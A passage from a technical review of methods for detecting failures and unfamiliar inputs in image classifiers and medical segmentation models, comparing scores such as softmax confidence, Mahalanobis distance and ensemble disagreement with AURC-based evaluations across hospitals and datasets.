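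Another remedy is to model how common each kind of input is in training and reject the rare ones. But even a perfect model of the training data may not be the best detector. Suppose familiar inputs are single numbers that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar ones follow the same distribution shifted to a mean of 2. The true density of the familiar inputs is the same at −2 and +2, so a detector based on it gives both values the same score, although +2 is far more likely to be unfamiliar. This detector's AUROC is 0.86. A detector based on a badly wrong model, with its mean far below zero, scores higher numbers as more likely to be unfamiliar and reaches 0.92, the best possible AUROC.

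A detector should estimate the probability that an input is unfamiliar, which depends on how common that input is among both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Developers usually don't have a good sample of the unfamiliar inputs the detector will encounter.

### Outlier exposure

It is possible to use a substitute sample. In *outlier exposure*, the training set includes images from outside the task, and the network learns to spread its probability evenly over its classes for each of them. *Open-world machine learning* (2024), a review, gives the training loss as

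average loss on ordinary examples + λ × average loss on outliers

where the loss on an outlier is −(1/K) Σ log p(k) for K classes, and λ sets how much the outliers count. With ten classes, the outlier loss is about 2.3 for an even spread. It is 4.2 if the network gives one class 0.91 and the others 0.01 each. Hein and colleagues' CEDA works similarly but uses noise instead of real photographs.

Networks trained this way can recognize kinds of outlier that were not in the training set. Li and colleagues tested the method on a CIFAR-10 classifier, using a set of other photographs as the outliers. It improved the detection of most new classes, but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary images. Accuracy fell by more than 10% across the covariate-shifted collections they tested, which included CIFAR-10 images with noise, blur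 and other corruptions, and photographs of the same classes from other sources. The training had made the network uncertain about a wide range of images, including some it could otherwise have classified.

Outlier exposure can also make ordinary errors harder to find. *OpenMix* (2023) reports that it lowered error AUROC on familiar images and left the network underconfident about its correct answers. If correct answers and errors both receive low confidence, a threshold separates them poorly. A clinic that adopts outlier exposure to catch unknown diseases could therefore become less accurate on scans from a new machine and catch fewer ordinary misreadings.

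Adding a class for "anything else" has a related weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but failed to do the same with hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups.

### One test for methods from four fields

Most of these methods had never been compared on the same task. Jaeger and colleagues used AURC to evaluate scores from research on misclassification, unfamiliar inputs, selective prediction and uncertainty. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet on six image datasets.

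The table shows results for the transformer, with AURC in percent. Other researchers had proposed the maximum logit as a score for detecting new classes.

| Test images | Maximum softmax | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100), familiar | 1.42 | 2.35 | 2.14 |
| The same, corrupted | 6.90 | 7.90 | 8.34 |
| The same, with unseen subclasses | 7.00 | 8.61 | 15.8 |
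| Tissue slides from another hospital | 6.25 | 6.10 | 9.51 |
| CIFAR-100 with new classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8 | 22.6 | 21.9 |
| CIFAR-100 with house numbers | 45.6 | 45.2 | 47.0 |
| Wildlife photographs with new animals | 26.7 | 27.1 | 36.0 |

The figures in the last three rows are high partly because AURC counts every new-class image as an error. If half of the images show new classes, even a perfect ranking has an AURC of 15%. Only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

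On familiar images and under covariate shift, the maximum softmax probability, with or without dropout, was the best score or close to it. The Mahalanobis distance did much worse on unseen subclasses, with more than twice the AURC of softmax. The first mismatch could explain this, since an unseen breed of a known animal may lie far from the training examples and still be easy to classify, but AURC alone doesn't prove it.

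The results of Jaeger and colleagues suggest that no score was best for every kind of new class. They conclude instead that detectors of unfamiliar inputs had an advantage only for new classes from a completely different context, such as house numbers shown to a classifier of objects. But in their table, the distance score beat softmax on the similar-looking new classes from CIFAR-10, lost to it on house numbers, and did worst of all on unknown animals.

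The new-class rows also favor detectors of unfamiliarity, because Jaeger and colleagues removed familiar images that the network had misclassified to isolate the effect of new classes. In the earlier example, this would remove the 63 missed errors. A clinic cannot remove them, so the overall advantage of a detector that ignores such errors would be smaller in practice.

Disagreement between dropout samples was not better than the samples' average entropy on shifted images, although in theory it should be most useful for novel ones. Average entropy, which in theory should be most useful for ambiguous images, was generally better than disagreement on familiar images.

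Rounding may explain part of the softmax score's apparent weakness in other studies. A probability of 0.999999999 becomes exactly 1 when stored as a 32-bit number, so many confident predictions tie and can't be ranked against each other. On CIFAR-10, the transformer's error AUROC was 0.859 with 32-bit numbers and 0.949 with 64-bit ones. Jaeger and colleagues used 64-bit numbers, but in a comparison that used 32-bit numbers, rounding alone could make the distance score look better than softmax.

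### Errors, unfamiliarity or both

Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should test monitors on how well they detect the model's errors, and should include unfamiliar images in the test. They do not call for discarding existing detectors, since the same scores can be used to detect both unfamiliar images and errors. Liang and colleagues similarly count errors on familiar images, new classes and covariate-shifted images in a single selective risk. They call a detector of unfamiliar inputs a weak form of selective prediction because it deals directly only with new classes. They add that real detectors also reject some familiar images that the model had classified correctly.

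*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) combines two scores to detect both wrong answers and unfamiliar images. Each score has its own threshold, and an answer is accepted only if the image seems familiar and the classifier seems confident. On CIFAR-100 mixed with very different images, the most helpful second score lowered AURC from 36.8% with softmax alone to 31.3%. With similar-looking new classes, the best improvement was from 20.3% to 19.6%.

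These gains are optimistic because, for each level of coverage, the measure uses the pair of thresholds that works best on the test images, so adding a second score can never make the result worse. In a more realistic test, the team chose the thresholds on one set of new classes and applied them to another. F1 was 24.4 with softmax alone and 26.0 with both scores. With thresholds chosen on the test images, F1 with both scores would have been 31.9. Choosing them on other classes therefore lowered F1 by 5.9 points, more than the 1.6 points gained by adding the second score. All the unfamiliar images in these experiments also belonged to new classes, so the experiments could not show how many distant but easy cases the second threshold would reject.

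Error detectors also have threshold problems. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tuned the thresholds of 24 monitors to catch errors and tested each monitor against nine kinds of change. The thresholds worked best when the tuning data included examples of the change used in the test. Adding examples of other changes did not help, and a threshold tuned only on familiar images was at least as good. The other changes produced such a wide range of scores that the best threshold for the mixture suited none of them well. Judging monitors by the errors they catch makes an evaluation more meaningful, but developers still need to know something about what will change in order to set a good threshold.

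### The case for an unfamiliarity alarm

An error monitor can also stop working because it depends on the model that is failing. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* with a network that locates runways in images taken during landing. Their input alarm rejects an image if its brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges is extreme compared with the training data, and does not use the network. Their error monitor rejects a detection if the network's final-layer values fall outside the range seen in correct training detections.

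The table gives each figure as a share of all images in the row.

| Images | Network wrong | Input alarm: errors caught | Input alarm: right answers rejected | Error monitor: errors caught | Error monitor: right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.2% | 4.1% | 15.0% | 4.0% | 6.6% |
| Slightly brightened | 28.1% | 23.8% | 57.2% | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 28.1% | 66.6% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
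| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 4.7% | 8.5% |

Under heavy noise, the error monitor rejected nearly half of the right answers and only 6% of the wrong ones, so it was much worse than rejecting images at random. The input alarm rejected everything, which is sensible when four in five answers are wrong. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend filtering out clearly abnormal images first and using the error monitor on the rest.

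In the other rows, the input alarm could barely distinguish errors from correct answers. In heavy fog it rejected 95% of the images, and about 30% of those were errors, compared with 29% of all the foggy images. On the original images, 21% of its rejections were errors, compared with 20% of all images. It caught errors in the fog only by rejecting nearly everything, including most of the 71% of images that the network got right. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable if such conditions are rare, but conclude that the monitors still reject too many correct answers for a safety-critical system.

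They also tested a third monitor, which checks the aircraft's position and angle against the conditions the system was designed for. Engineers can verify such fixed rules, which helps with certification. But an aircraft in fog can be in the right position, so the rules would not detect the fog unless they also covered the weather.

A detector may be more useful for monitoring a stream of images than for judging single ones. *TERMon* (2026), a monitor for small devices, flagged only 13.6% of unfamiliar house numbers and wrongly flagged 1.03% of ordinary images, which makes it far too weak to decide about individual images. But a clinic using a detector with the same rates could raise an alarm whenever at least five of the last 100 images were flagged. If the flags are independent, the alarm would go off for about 0.4% of ordinary batches and more than 99% of batches made up entirely of unfamiliar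 images.

Such an alarm would show that the clinic's images had changed, but not whether the model was getting them wrong. A batch of severe but easy retinal cases could set it off. The clinic would have to label some of the new images to decide whether to retrain the model, move the threshold or change nothing.

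## Prostate and hippocampus scans: ranking hospitals instead of failures

A score that only recognizes which hospital a scan came from can look like a good error detector if the test mixes easy and hard hospitals. Simon Joham and colleagues found signs of this in *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection*, which compares scores for detecting failures in *segmentation*, or outlining an organ on a scan. One weak score had an excess AURC of 5.5 hundredths when they ranked the prostate scans from all hospitals together, but 7.5 when they ranked each hospital's scans separately and averaged the results. They concluded that pooling hospitals improves the result of a score that sorts them by difficulty, even if it misses the failures within each hospital.

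### Outlining an organ at an unfamiliar hospital

The usual measure of an outline's quality is the *Dice score*, which compares it with an expert's outline:

Dice = 2 × volume inside both outlines ÷ (volume inside the model's + volume inside the expert's)

Dice is 1 when the outlines coincide and 0 when they don't overlap. If each encloses 50 ml and they share 40 ml, Dice is 0.8. There is no general cut-off below which an outline counts as failed, so Joham and colleagues used 1 − Dice as the risk of each case. Selective risk is the average of 1 − Dice among the accepted scans.

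Each organ had its own standard segmentation model, trained on scans from one reference site and tested on scans from other sites. The table describes the prostate sites, with Dice scores in percent.

| Site | Scanner setup | Scans | Mean Dice | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RUNMC (reference) | Surface coil, 3 tesla | 30 | 92.8 | 2.0 |
| HK | Endorectal coil, 1.5 tesla | 12 | 89.0 | 2.6 |
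| UCL | No coil, 1.5 or 3 tesla | 13 | 86.0 | 3.8 |
| I2CVB | No coil, 3 tesla | 19 | 68.2 | 16.4 |
| BMC | Endorectal coil, 1.5 tesla | 30 | 63.1 | 22.4 |
| BIDMC | Endorectal coil, 3 tesla | 12 | 18.0 | 19.0 |

An endorectal coil, a receiver placed in the rectum, changes how the whole image looks. But the model did very well at one of the three hospitals that used the coil and very badly at another.

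The second organ was the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. The reference scans came from healthy people. Mean Dice was 78.9 on scans from a held-out site with schizophrenia patients and healthy people, and 54.6 on HarP, a collection that includes elderly people and Alzheimer's patients.

The team wanted scores that a hospital could compute without access to the model's internals. They compared several kinds:

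- whole-image distances from the reference scans, using either *radiomic features* (standard numerical descriptions of brightness, texture and shape) or the features of DINOv3, a general-purpose foundation model for images;
- a mask-aware DINOv3 distance, which draws the predicted outline on the scan and uses only the features of image patches that overlap it;
- a mask-shape distance, which compares properties of the predicted outline, such as its roundness and largest diameter, with those of correct outlines;
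- an atlas score, which aligns the scan with each reference scan, carries the predicted outline across, and takes the best Dice score against the expert outlines there;
- ensemble disagreement, which compares the outlines of the five networks that make up the model. Unlike the others, it needs each network's separate output.

### Two hospitals, twenty scans

Sites that differ this much in difficulty create an *easy-to-rank shift*, in which a score gets credit for separating whole groups of cases even if it doesn't find individual errors. Suppose a model outlines nine of ten scans correctly at hospital A and one of ten at hospital B, and each failure counts as a risk of 1 and each good outline as 0.

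The first detector distinguishes only between hospitals, ranking all of A's scans above all of B's and ordering them at random within each hospital. The second ranks the scans perfectly within each hospital but scores each hospital on a separate scale. When we pool its scores, the two hospitals' scans alternate, starting with A's best and then B's best. The table gives excess AURC in hundredths, with the first detector's values averaged over many shuffles.

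| Detector | Excess AURC, pooled | Excess AURC, within sites | Error AUROC, pooled | Error AUROC, within sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizes only the hospital | 6.7 | 14.1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Perfect within each hospital | 15.6 | 0 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Random | 33.4 | 14.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The first detector does better on the pooled figures, although it is useless to either hospital. If A uses this detector's score to refer half of its scans, it has an even chance of missing its one failure.

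Large differences between hospitals have produced a similar effect in diagnosis. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. In one system 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, and in the other 1.2% did. The network's AUC was 0.931 on the pooled test images, but only 0.805 and 0.733 within the two systems. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

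In another experiment, Zech and colleagues kept the overall rate of pneumonia fixed and varied the difference in rates between the two hospital systems. When the rates were equal, pooled AUC was 0.739. When the rates were 9.9% at one system and 0.1% at the other, pooled AUC rose to 0.899, but AUC at a third system fell from 0.732 to 0.641. A separate network identified the source of more than 99.9% of the X-rays from the first two systems, so a model could easily use the hospital as a cue.

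### Pooled and within-site results

The next table gives the prostate results of Joham and colleagues, in hundredths, with 95% intervals for the within-site averages. The last two columns show each value divided by a rough estimate for a random ranking.

| Score | Pooled | Within sites | Interval, within sites | Pooled ÷ random | Within ÷ random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-image radiomic distance, unscaled | 5.5 | 7.5 | 4.5–9.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
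| Whole-image radiomic distance, Mahalanobis | 6.6 | 5.6 | 3.9–7.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Whole-image DINOv3 distance | 6.6 | 7.3 | 3.9–9.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Mask-aware DINOv3 distance | 3.8 | 3.0 | 1.5–4.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Mask-shape distance | 1.4 | 2.8 | 1.3–4.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Atlas score | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.2–3.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

In the first and third rows, the pooled value is lower than the within-site one. Joham and colleagues infer that these two scores separated easy hospitals from hard ones but did not rank cases well within a hospital.

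But a lower pooled value does not prove this. The mask-shape distance also has a lower pooled value, 1.4 against 2.8, yet it was one of the best scores by either measure. The second whole-image radiomic distance has a higher pooled value, even though it too ignores the predicted outline.

Part of the difficulty is that pooled and within-site values have different scales. Excess AURC can be large only if risk varies between cases, and risk varies more across five hospitals than within one. In the two-hospital example, a random ranking had an excess AURC of 33.4 when the sites were pooled and 14.1 within sites. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues, 2024) adjusts for this by dividing excess AURC by its value for a random ranking, the same ratio as in the comparison of cloudy satellite images.

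Assuming a plausible spread of Dice scores around each site's mean, a random ranking of the prostate scans would have an excess of about 18 when the sites are pooled and 9.5 within sites. The last two columns use these estimates. Relative to a random ranking, every score in the table does better when the sites are pooled, including the two that seemed to do worse. Segmentation quality usually differs more between scans from different hospitals than between scans from the same one, so any score that tracks quality can rank them more easily.

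A better test compares each score with a baseline that uses only the hospital. Ranking the five hospitals by their mean Dice, with the scans inside each in random order, would give an AURC of about 0.20, compared with 0.35 for a random ranking, and a pooled excess of about 0.04. The mask-shape distance and the atlas score are well below this excess, so they must also have ranked scans within hospitals better than chance. The three whole-image distances are above it, so they did not sort the hospitals perfectly. The endorectal coils may be one reason, since they probably made the scans from HK distant from the training data but still easy to segment.

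The within-site column is therefore the better evidence for Joham and colleagues' conclusion. Within hospitals, two of the whole-image scores were at 0.8 of the random value, which is not much better than chance. Even this is uncertain, because their intervals run from about half the random value to slightly above it.

The two best distance scores also support this conclusion. When pooled, the mask-shape distance was clearly better than the mask-aware DINOv3 distance (1.4 versus 3.8), but within sites they were nearly equal (2.8 versus 3.0). A developer who looked only at the pooled values would see a large advantage that might not help any single hospital. However, the interval for the within-site difference extends almost 2 hundredths in one direction and 1.5 hundredths in the other, so one score could still be noticeably better within sites.

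Information about the outline mattered more than the choice of foundation model. Drawing the outline on the scan without restricting the features to that region left the DINOv3 distance at 7.7 within sites. Restricting the features without drawing the outline lowered it to 4.0, and doing both gave 3.0. Two foundation models trained on medical images had no consistent advantage over DINOv3. A distance between whole images is a poor proxy for error here because a correct and an incorrect outline of the same scan get the same score.

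### What an average over hospitals hides

The within-site average also has weaknesses. It gives the 12 scans from BIDMC as much weight as the 30 from BMC. Mean Dice at BIDMC was 18, so a clinic there would probably reject nearly every outline, and it hardly matters whether a score ranks a Dice of 10 below one of 30. At HK and UCL, nearly all outlines were good and similar, so even a random ranking would have a small excess. The average therefore depends mostly on 61 scans from the other three hospitals.

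The hippocampus data have a different imbalance: HarP supplies 270 of the 320 test cases, so it largely determines the pooled result. The whole-image DINOv3 distance scored 3.9 pooled and 2.9 within sites, but the lower within-site value doesn't necessarily mean that it ranked individual cases better. Dice at the smaller site had a standard deviation of only 2.6 points, so excess AURC there would be low however the cases were ranked, and equal weighting makes that site half of the within-site average. Each person's left and right hippocampus also count as separate cases, so there are fewer patients than cases.

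Statisticians have studied the same choice for models that predict a patient's risk. Van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, recommend ranking patients within each center when the model will guide decisions there. They used data on 2,081 patients from 35 centers to test a model that predicts death after a brain injury. Its *concordance*, the chance that it gives the higher risk to the patient with the worse outcome, averaged 0.75 when every center counted equally and 0.84 when centers with more precise estimates counted more.

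van Klaveren and colleagues preferred a method that allows for real differences between centers. It gave an average of 0.77 and predicted that concordance at a new center would lie between 0.60 and 0.95. For a hospital considering such a model, the range is more informative than the average. The same method would give a very wide range for the prostate scores, since there are only five test hospitals.

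Choosing the groups matters outside medicine too. In *From Failure Prediction to Component Selection in Semantic Segmentation*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ranked regions in outlined street scenes by how likely they were to be wrong. When they pooled the regions from all images, one score had a higher error AUROC than another, 0.8420 against 0.8375. But when they kept the most trusted 90% of regions in each image, the same score left more failures, 24.7% against 24.5%. Both differences are small, and the two measures also weight images differently.

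### When pooling is the right test

Joham and colleagues recommend reporting both measures because some users need a ranking across hospitals. For example, a research team that collects outlines from many sites may have enough experts to correct only some of them. In the two-hospital example, suppose the experts have time to check ten of the twenty scans. The detector that recognizes only the hospital sends them all ten from B, and nine of those are failures. The detector that is perfect within each hospital sends five from each, and only six of those ten are failures.

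Knowing which hospital has the most failures is useful to this team, but a simpler method could also identify it. Experts could estimate each hospital's failure rate by checking a few of its outlines, then review the worst hospital first. A detector for individual scans should do better than that, and a result pooled across hospitals does not by itself show whether it does.

Pooling also tests whether scores mean the same thing at every hospital. The second detector in the example would work well if each hospital set its own threshold, but a single threshold for both would accept too many failures at B and reject too many good outlines at A. Evaluating each hospital separately cannot reveal this problem, because it never compares scans from different hospitals.

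### Do ensembles only sort hospitals?

The benchmark by Zenk and colleagues, published in *Medical Image Analysis* in 2025, pooled familiar and unfamiliar scans and ranked them together for most of its datasets. Its best score was ensemble disagreement, which is the average Dice score across the ten possible pairs of outlines from five trained networks. The table gives AURC in hundredths.

| Model and score | Brain tumor | Covid lesions | Heart | Kidney tumor | Prostate |
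|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, mean entropy | 20.1 | 36.5 | 14.8 | 16.1 | 27.3 |
| One network, Mahalanobis distance | 15.3 | 28.5 | 15.0 | 15.1 | 33.7 |
| Five networks, mean entropy | 16.6 | 33.1 | 13.8 | 14.3 | 23.4 |
| Five networks, disagreement | 10.5 | 24.0 | 11.8 | 8.4 | 23.0 |

The last two rows use the same outlines, so their results differ only because of the ranking. Ranking by disagreement did better on all five datasets, but its lead on prostate scans was negligible. When Zenk and colleagues instead tested how well each score recognized unfamiliar scans, the Mahalanobis distance did best on most datasets.

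In segmentation, mean entropy can make a good outline of a large organ look doubtful. Networks tend to be uncertain along the edge of an organ, where experts' outlines also differ slightly, and a large organ has more edge, which raises the average over the whole scan. Disagreement is a comparison of whole outlines, so a little uncertainty along the edge affects it less.

The kidney results suggest that the ensemble's advantage did not come only from ranking sites. Zenk and colleagues split that dataset at random, without holding out any hospital, and disagreement still reduced AURC from 14.3 to 8.4. Joham and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Within sites on hippocampus scans, disagreement beat the mask-shape distance by 1.1 hundredths and the mask-aware DINOv3 distance by 0.7, though the second difference was barely significant. On prostate scans, its within-site excess was 3.7, higher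 than for the atlas score or either distance, but none of these differences was clear.

Disagreement between networks cannot reveal an error they all make. In one kidney scan, the networks agreed on an outline that included an extra kidney and masses outside the kidneys, so the score was high and the mistake was a silent failure like those in classification. The mask-shape distance might have caught it, since an outline with an extra organ has an unusual shape. Joham and colleagues warn that shape may help less with tumors and other lesions, which have no standard shape.

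### Two signals for brain tumors

Le, Tran and Le (2026), in *Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets*, tested a score for outlines of gliomas, a type of brain tumor. The score measures whether the outline depends on the scan's appearance, rather than how unusual that appearance is. The method replaces the average and spread of each feature inside the network, which partly reflect the scanner, with those of a training scan, and the network then produces a new outline. The method does this four times, and a large average change in the outline suggests that the original was unreliable.

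Le and colleagues compared this *context sensitivity* with the entropy of the original prediction, and averaged the two rankings. They used two collections, BraTS and UTSW, and counted the worst fifth of the outlines in each test as failures. The table gives error AUROC.

| Trained on → tested on | Entropy | Context sensitivity | Both | Disagreement of three networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BraTS → BraTS | 0.871 | 0.932 | 0.923 | 0.930 |
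| BraTS → UTSW | 0.807 | 0.893 | 0.895 | 0.899 |
| UTSW → BraTS | 0.760 | 0.842 | 0.826 | 0.808 |
| UTSW → UTSW | 0.905 | 0.826 | 0.920 | 0.852 |
| Average | 0.836 | 0.873 | 0.891 | 0.872 |

Each test ranks scans from only one collection, so a score does no better if it separates BraTS scans from UTSW scans. But BraTS contains scans from several hospitals, so a score could still do better by separating scans by hospital within BraTS.

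Le and colleagues conclude that the two signals catch different failures, and that combining them works better than a three-network ensemble but requires training only one network. The average result supports this, but nearly all of the combination's gain over context sensitivity alone comes from the last test, which has 71 patients. In the largest test, with 357 patients, the gain was 0.002 and the ensemble did slightly better. In the other two, adding entropy made the result worse. The team also chose the combination using these same data, and they call for independent validation.

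The averages and spreads that the new score replaces also contain information about the disease, so the score does not isolate the effect of the scanner. A simple classifier predicted the tumor's grade from them with a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Le and colleagues also tried training the network to produce the same outline after each replacement. This did not consistently improve the outlines, and it made context sensitivity worse at detecting failures.

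## Attempts to repair the ranking: rescaled confidence and added distance

When ranking by confidence doesn't put the errors last, a developer can rescale the confidence scores to match the model's accuracy or add a second signal, such as feature distance. Rescaling hardly changes the order of the predictions. Adding distance can improve the order, though usually only a little, and in one controlled test it made the order worse. Neither repair works well on cases that look like typical members of the wrong class.

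### Five parts of the gap to a perfect ranking

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, ask why real abstention rules perform worse than a perfect one. If a model is right on a share *a* of all cases, a perfect ranking makes every answered case correct up to a coverage of *a*. At any higher coverage *c*, its accuracy on the answered cases is *a* ÷ *c*. The gap at each coverage is the perfect ranking's accuracy minus the model's actual accuracy. The average gap over all coverages equals excess AURC.

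Rabanser and Papernot bound the gap by a sum of five parts:

- *Bayes noise*: errors that no model could avoid, because the input does not settle the label;
- *approximation error*: extra errors made by a model too limited to find the best answer;
- *ranking error*: accuracy lost because the score accepts the wrong cases;
- *statistical error*: the uncertainty from measuring the gap on n test cases, which shrinks like 1 ÷ √n;
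- a remainder that covers imperfect training and distribution shift.

A better score can directly reduce only the ranking error. Let q(x) be the true chance that the model's answer to x is right. The ranking error at coverage c is the average of q over the share c of cases with the highest q, minus the average of q over the cases the model accepts. Suppose a model is right on 80% of all cases and on 90% of the half it answers. With a perfect ranking, it would be right on 100% of the half it answers, so the gap is 10 points. If it would be right on 96% of the half with the highest q, the ranking error is 6 points, and no score based on the same inputs can remove the other 4.

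The paper's formula for approximation error doesn't quite match its description. The formula compares the chance that the answer is right with the chance that the case is positive. If a model calls every patient diseased when each has a 10% chance of disease, the formula gives an approximation error of zero, although "healthy" would be the better answer. At low coverage the gap is 90 points, but Bayes noise, approximation error and ranking error, which should bound it, add up to only 10. Defining approximation error as the errors beyond those of the best possible classifier restores the bound.

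Experiments support this account. On *two moons*, an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents, the gap from the perfect curve widened when noise made the crescents overlap, and it was larger for a straight-line classifier than for a small neural network. On photographs, more capable networks came closer to the perfect curve. These networks often both answer more accurately and rank their answers better, so the parts of the gap are hard to separate in practice.

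### The gap under shift

Rabanser and Papernot tested shift by training a classifier on the original two moons, then slanting the test points, rotating them by 30 degrees or moving them sideways. They also tested photographs from CIFAR-10 with 15 kinds of corruption at five severities (CIFAR-10C), and tissue slides from Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset whose test slides come from a different hospital system than its training slides. The gap below the perfect curve grew as the shift got stronger, and it was also wider for the tissue slides from the new hospital system.

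*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), a doctoral thesis that contains a version of this work, reports an excess AURC of about 0.004 for clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.106 at the highest corruption severity. Falling accuracy alone could account for some of this increase, but the ranking itself almost certainly deteriorated too. A random ranking never has an excess AURC above 0.368, so the figure for corrupted images is at least 29% of what a random ranking would give. The figure for clean images could be that large a share only if the network were right on more than 98.6% of them, and Gogulapati's network of a similar design was right on 93%.

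The two-moons example also shows why some of these errors are hard to detect. After the rotation, a point from one crescent can land where the other crescent used to be. Any score based on position then rates it as an ordinary member of the wrong class.

The bound's term for shift measures how much the new data differ from the old. It does not identify such errors, because a large difference can be harmless. Severe retinal disease, for instance, differs clearly from moderate disease but was easier for most networks to recognize.

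### Why rescaling leaves the order almost intact

A rescaling that never reverses two scores cannot reduce ranking error, however well it calibrates them. Temperature scaling is a slight exception when there are three or more classes, because it divides the logits and not the final probabilities. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with two inputs:

| Logits | Confidence at temperature 1 | Confidence at temperature 3 |
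|---|---|---|
| −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

The second input has one close rival and one remote one. At temperature 1 the remote rival barely affects confidence, and the close one makes this input the less certain of the two. A higher temperature weights the rivals more equally, which lowers the first input's confidence more because both of its rivals are fairly close.

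Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are very rare, because two inputs have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. But that doesn't show that swaps are rare, because when the temperature changes from 1 to 3, every pair of inputs whose confidences cross once in between changes places. The number of such pairs has to be measured, and Rabanser's results for CIFAR-100 suggest that the overall effect is tiny.

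| Network | Measure | Softmax confidence | Temperature scaling | Self-adaptive training | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | Excess AURC | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.081 | 0.065 |
| | Calibration error | 0.142 | 0.008 | 0.116 | 0.019 |
| ResNet-18 | Excess AURC | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| | Calibration error | 0.052 | 0.045 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50 | Excess AURC | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
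| | Calibration error | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.030 |

For the small network, temperature scaling removed 94% of the calibration error but lowered excess AURC by only 0.001. It therefore does almost nothing about confident errors, and under cloud it did not improve calibration either.

Self-adaptive training, which revises doubtful training labels as the network learns, did a little better. The ensemble did best, although it cannot catch errors that all its members make. Averaging networks did not reliably improve the ranking in Bernhardt and colleagues' tests, so some of the ensemble's advantage may come from higher accuracy.

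Other kinds of recalibration can make the ranking worse. Histogram binning replaces each score with the average accuracy of a group of similar scores, so many cases tie and the selection among them is random. Rabanser's thesis recommended a form of binning, along with learned transformations of the logits, to change the ranking. Rabanser and Papernot's paper advises against both, citing a comparison in which such methods consistently lowered error AUROC.

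The paper also proposes a test of whether a better ranking is possible. A second network learns to predict from the classifier's features which answers are wrong, and the test compares its squared error with that of the classifier's own confidence. On CIFAR-100, the second network's advantage over softmax confidence grew during training, with or without temperature scaling. The advantage grew little for the ensemble or for self-adaptive training. The test can mislead because squared error also penalizes poor calibration. A score that ranks every case perfectly but is always too high would still do worse than the second network. But the result is a reason to search the features for information about errors, as distance scores do.

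### Adding distance to confidence

Gogulapati tested a simple distance in the experiment on photographs from ten classes, using one trained network and no shifted images. The network made 708 errors on 10,000 test images. Gogulapati combined signals with a logistic regression, which predicts the probability of an error from their weighted sum, and fitted it on 1,000 separate images.

The last three columns of the table give the share of test images that each score could accept with a certified error rate of at most 5%, for three sizes of the labelled calibration set.

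| Score | Error AUROC | Errors in the 5,000 most trusted | Errors in the 9,000 most trusted | Coverage, 250 labels | Coverage, 500 labels | Coverage, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.923 | 8 | 283 | 70.8% | 80.4% | 84.8% |
| Entropy | 0.923 | 8 | 281 | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| Distance | 0.822 | 48 | 461 | none | none | 62.0% |
| Softmax and entropy | 0.924 | 8 | 282 | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
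| All three | 0.881 | 34 | 286 | none | 67.7% | 80.6% |

Adding distance lowered error AUROC by 0.042, much more than sampling variation in the test images would explain. The ranking worsened most among the most trusted answers. Errors in the top 5,000 rose from 8 to 34, while the number in the top 9,000 hardly changed.

Gogulapati suggests, without testing it, that the problem may come from how the signals are combined. Logistic regression fits probabilities rather than optimizing the ranking. Most of the network's confidence values are close to 1, but a few low ones raise the standard deviation, so a fall in confidence from 0.999 to 0.98 is only about a quarter of a standard deviation. Among confident answers, an uninformative difference in distance can therefore outweigh an informative difference in confidence.

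This result comes from one network and a basic distance. A better distance or a better way of combining the signals might have helped.

### A certified threshold and its limits

The certificates in the table are based on error counts. Before using any calibration labels, the experiment fixed 21 candidate thresholds for each of the five scores. For each threshold, it counted how many calibration images the rule accepted (m) and how many of those the network got wrong (k). By chance, k ÷ m could be lower than the true error rate, so the experiment computed an upper bound U, the error rate at which m images would contain k or fewer errors with probability δ.

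Five scores, 21 thresholds and three calibration sizes give 315 bounds to compute. Setting δ to 0.05 ÷ 315, or about 0.00016, keeps the chance that any of them fails below 5%. Among the thresholds with U at or below the target, the chosen one accepted the most calibration images. For entropy, this threshold accepted 846 of 1,000 calibration images. The answers to 15 of these were wrong, an error rate of 1.8%, and U was 4.0%, which met the 5% target. On the test images, the error rate among accepted answers was 2.1%.

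To certify a 5% error rate under this procedure, a rule must accept at least 171 calibration images with no errors, or at least 220 with one error. With only 250 labelled images, a few confident errors can rule out every threshold, and neither score that used distance could be certified.

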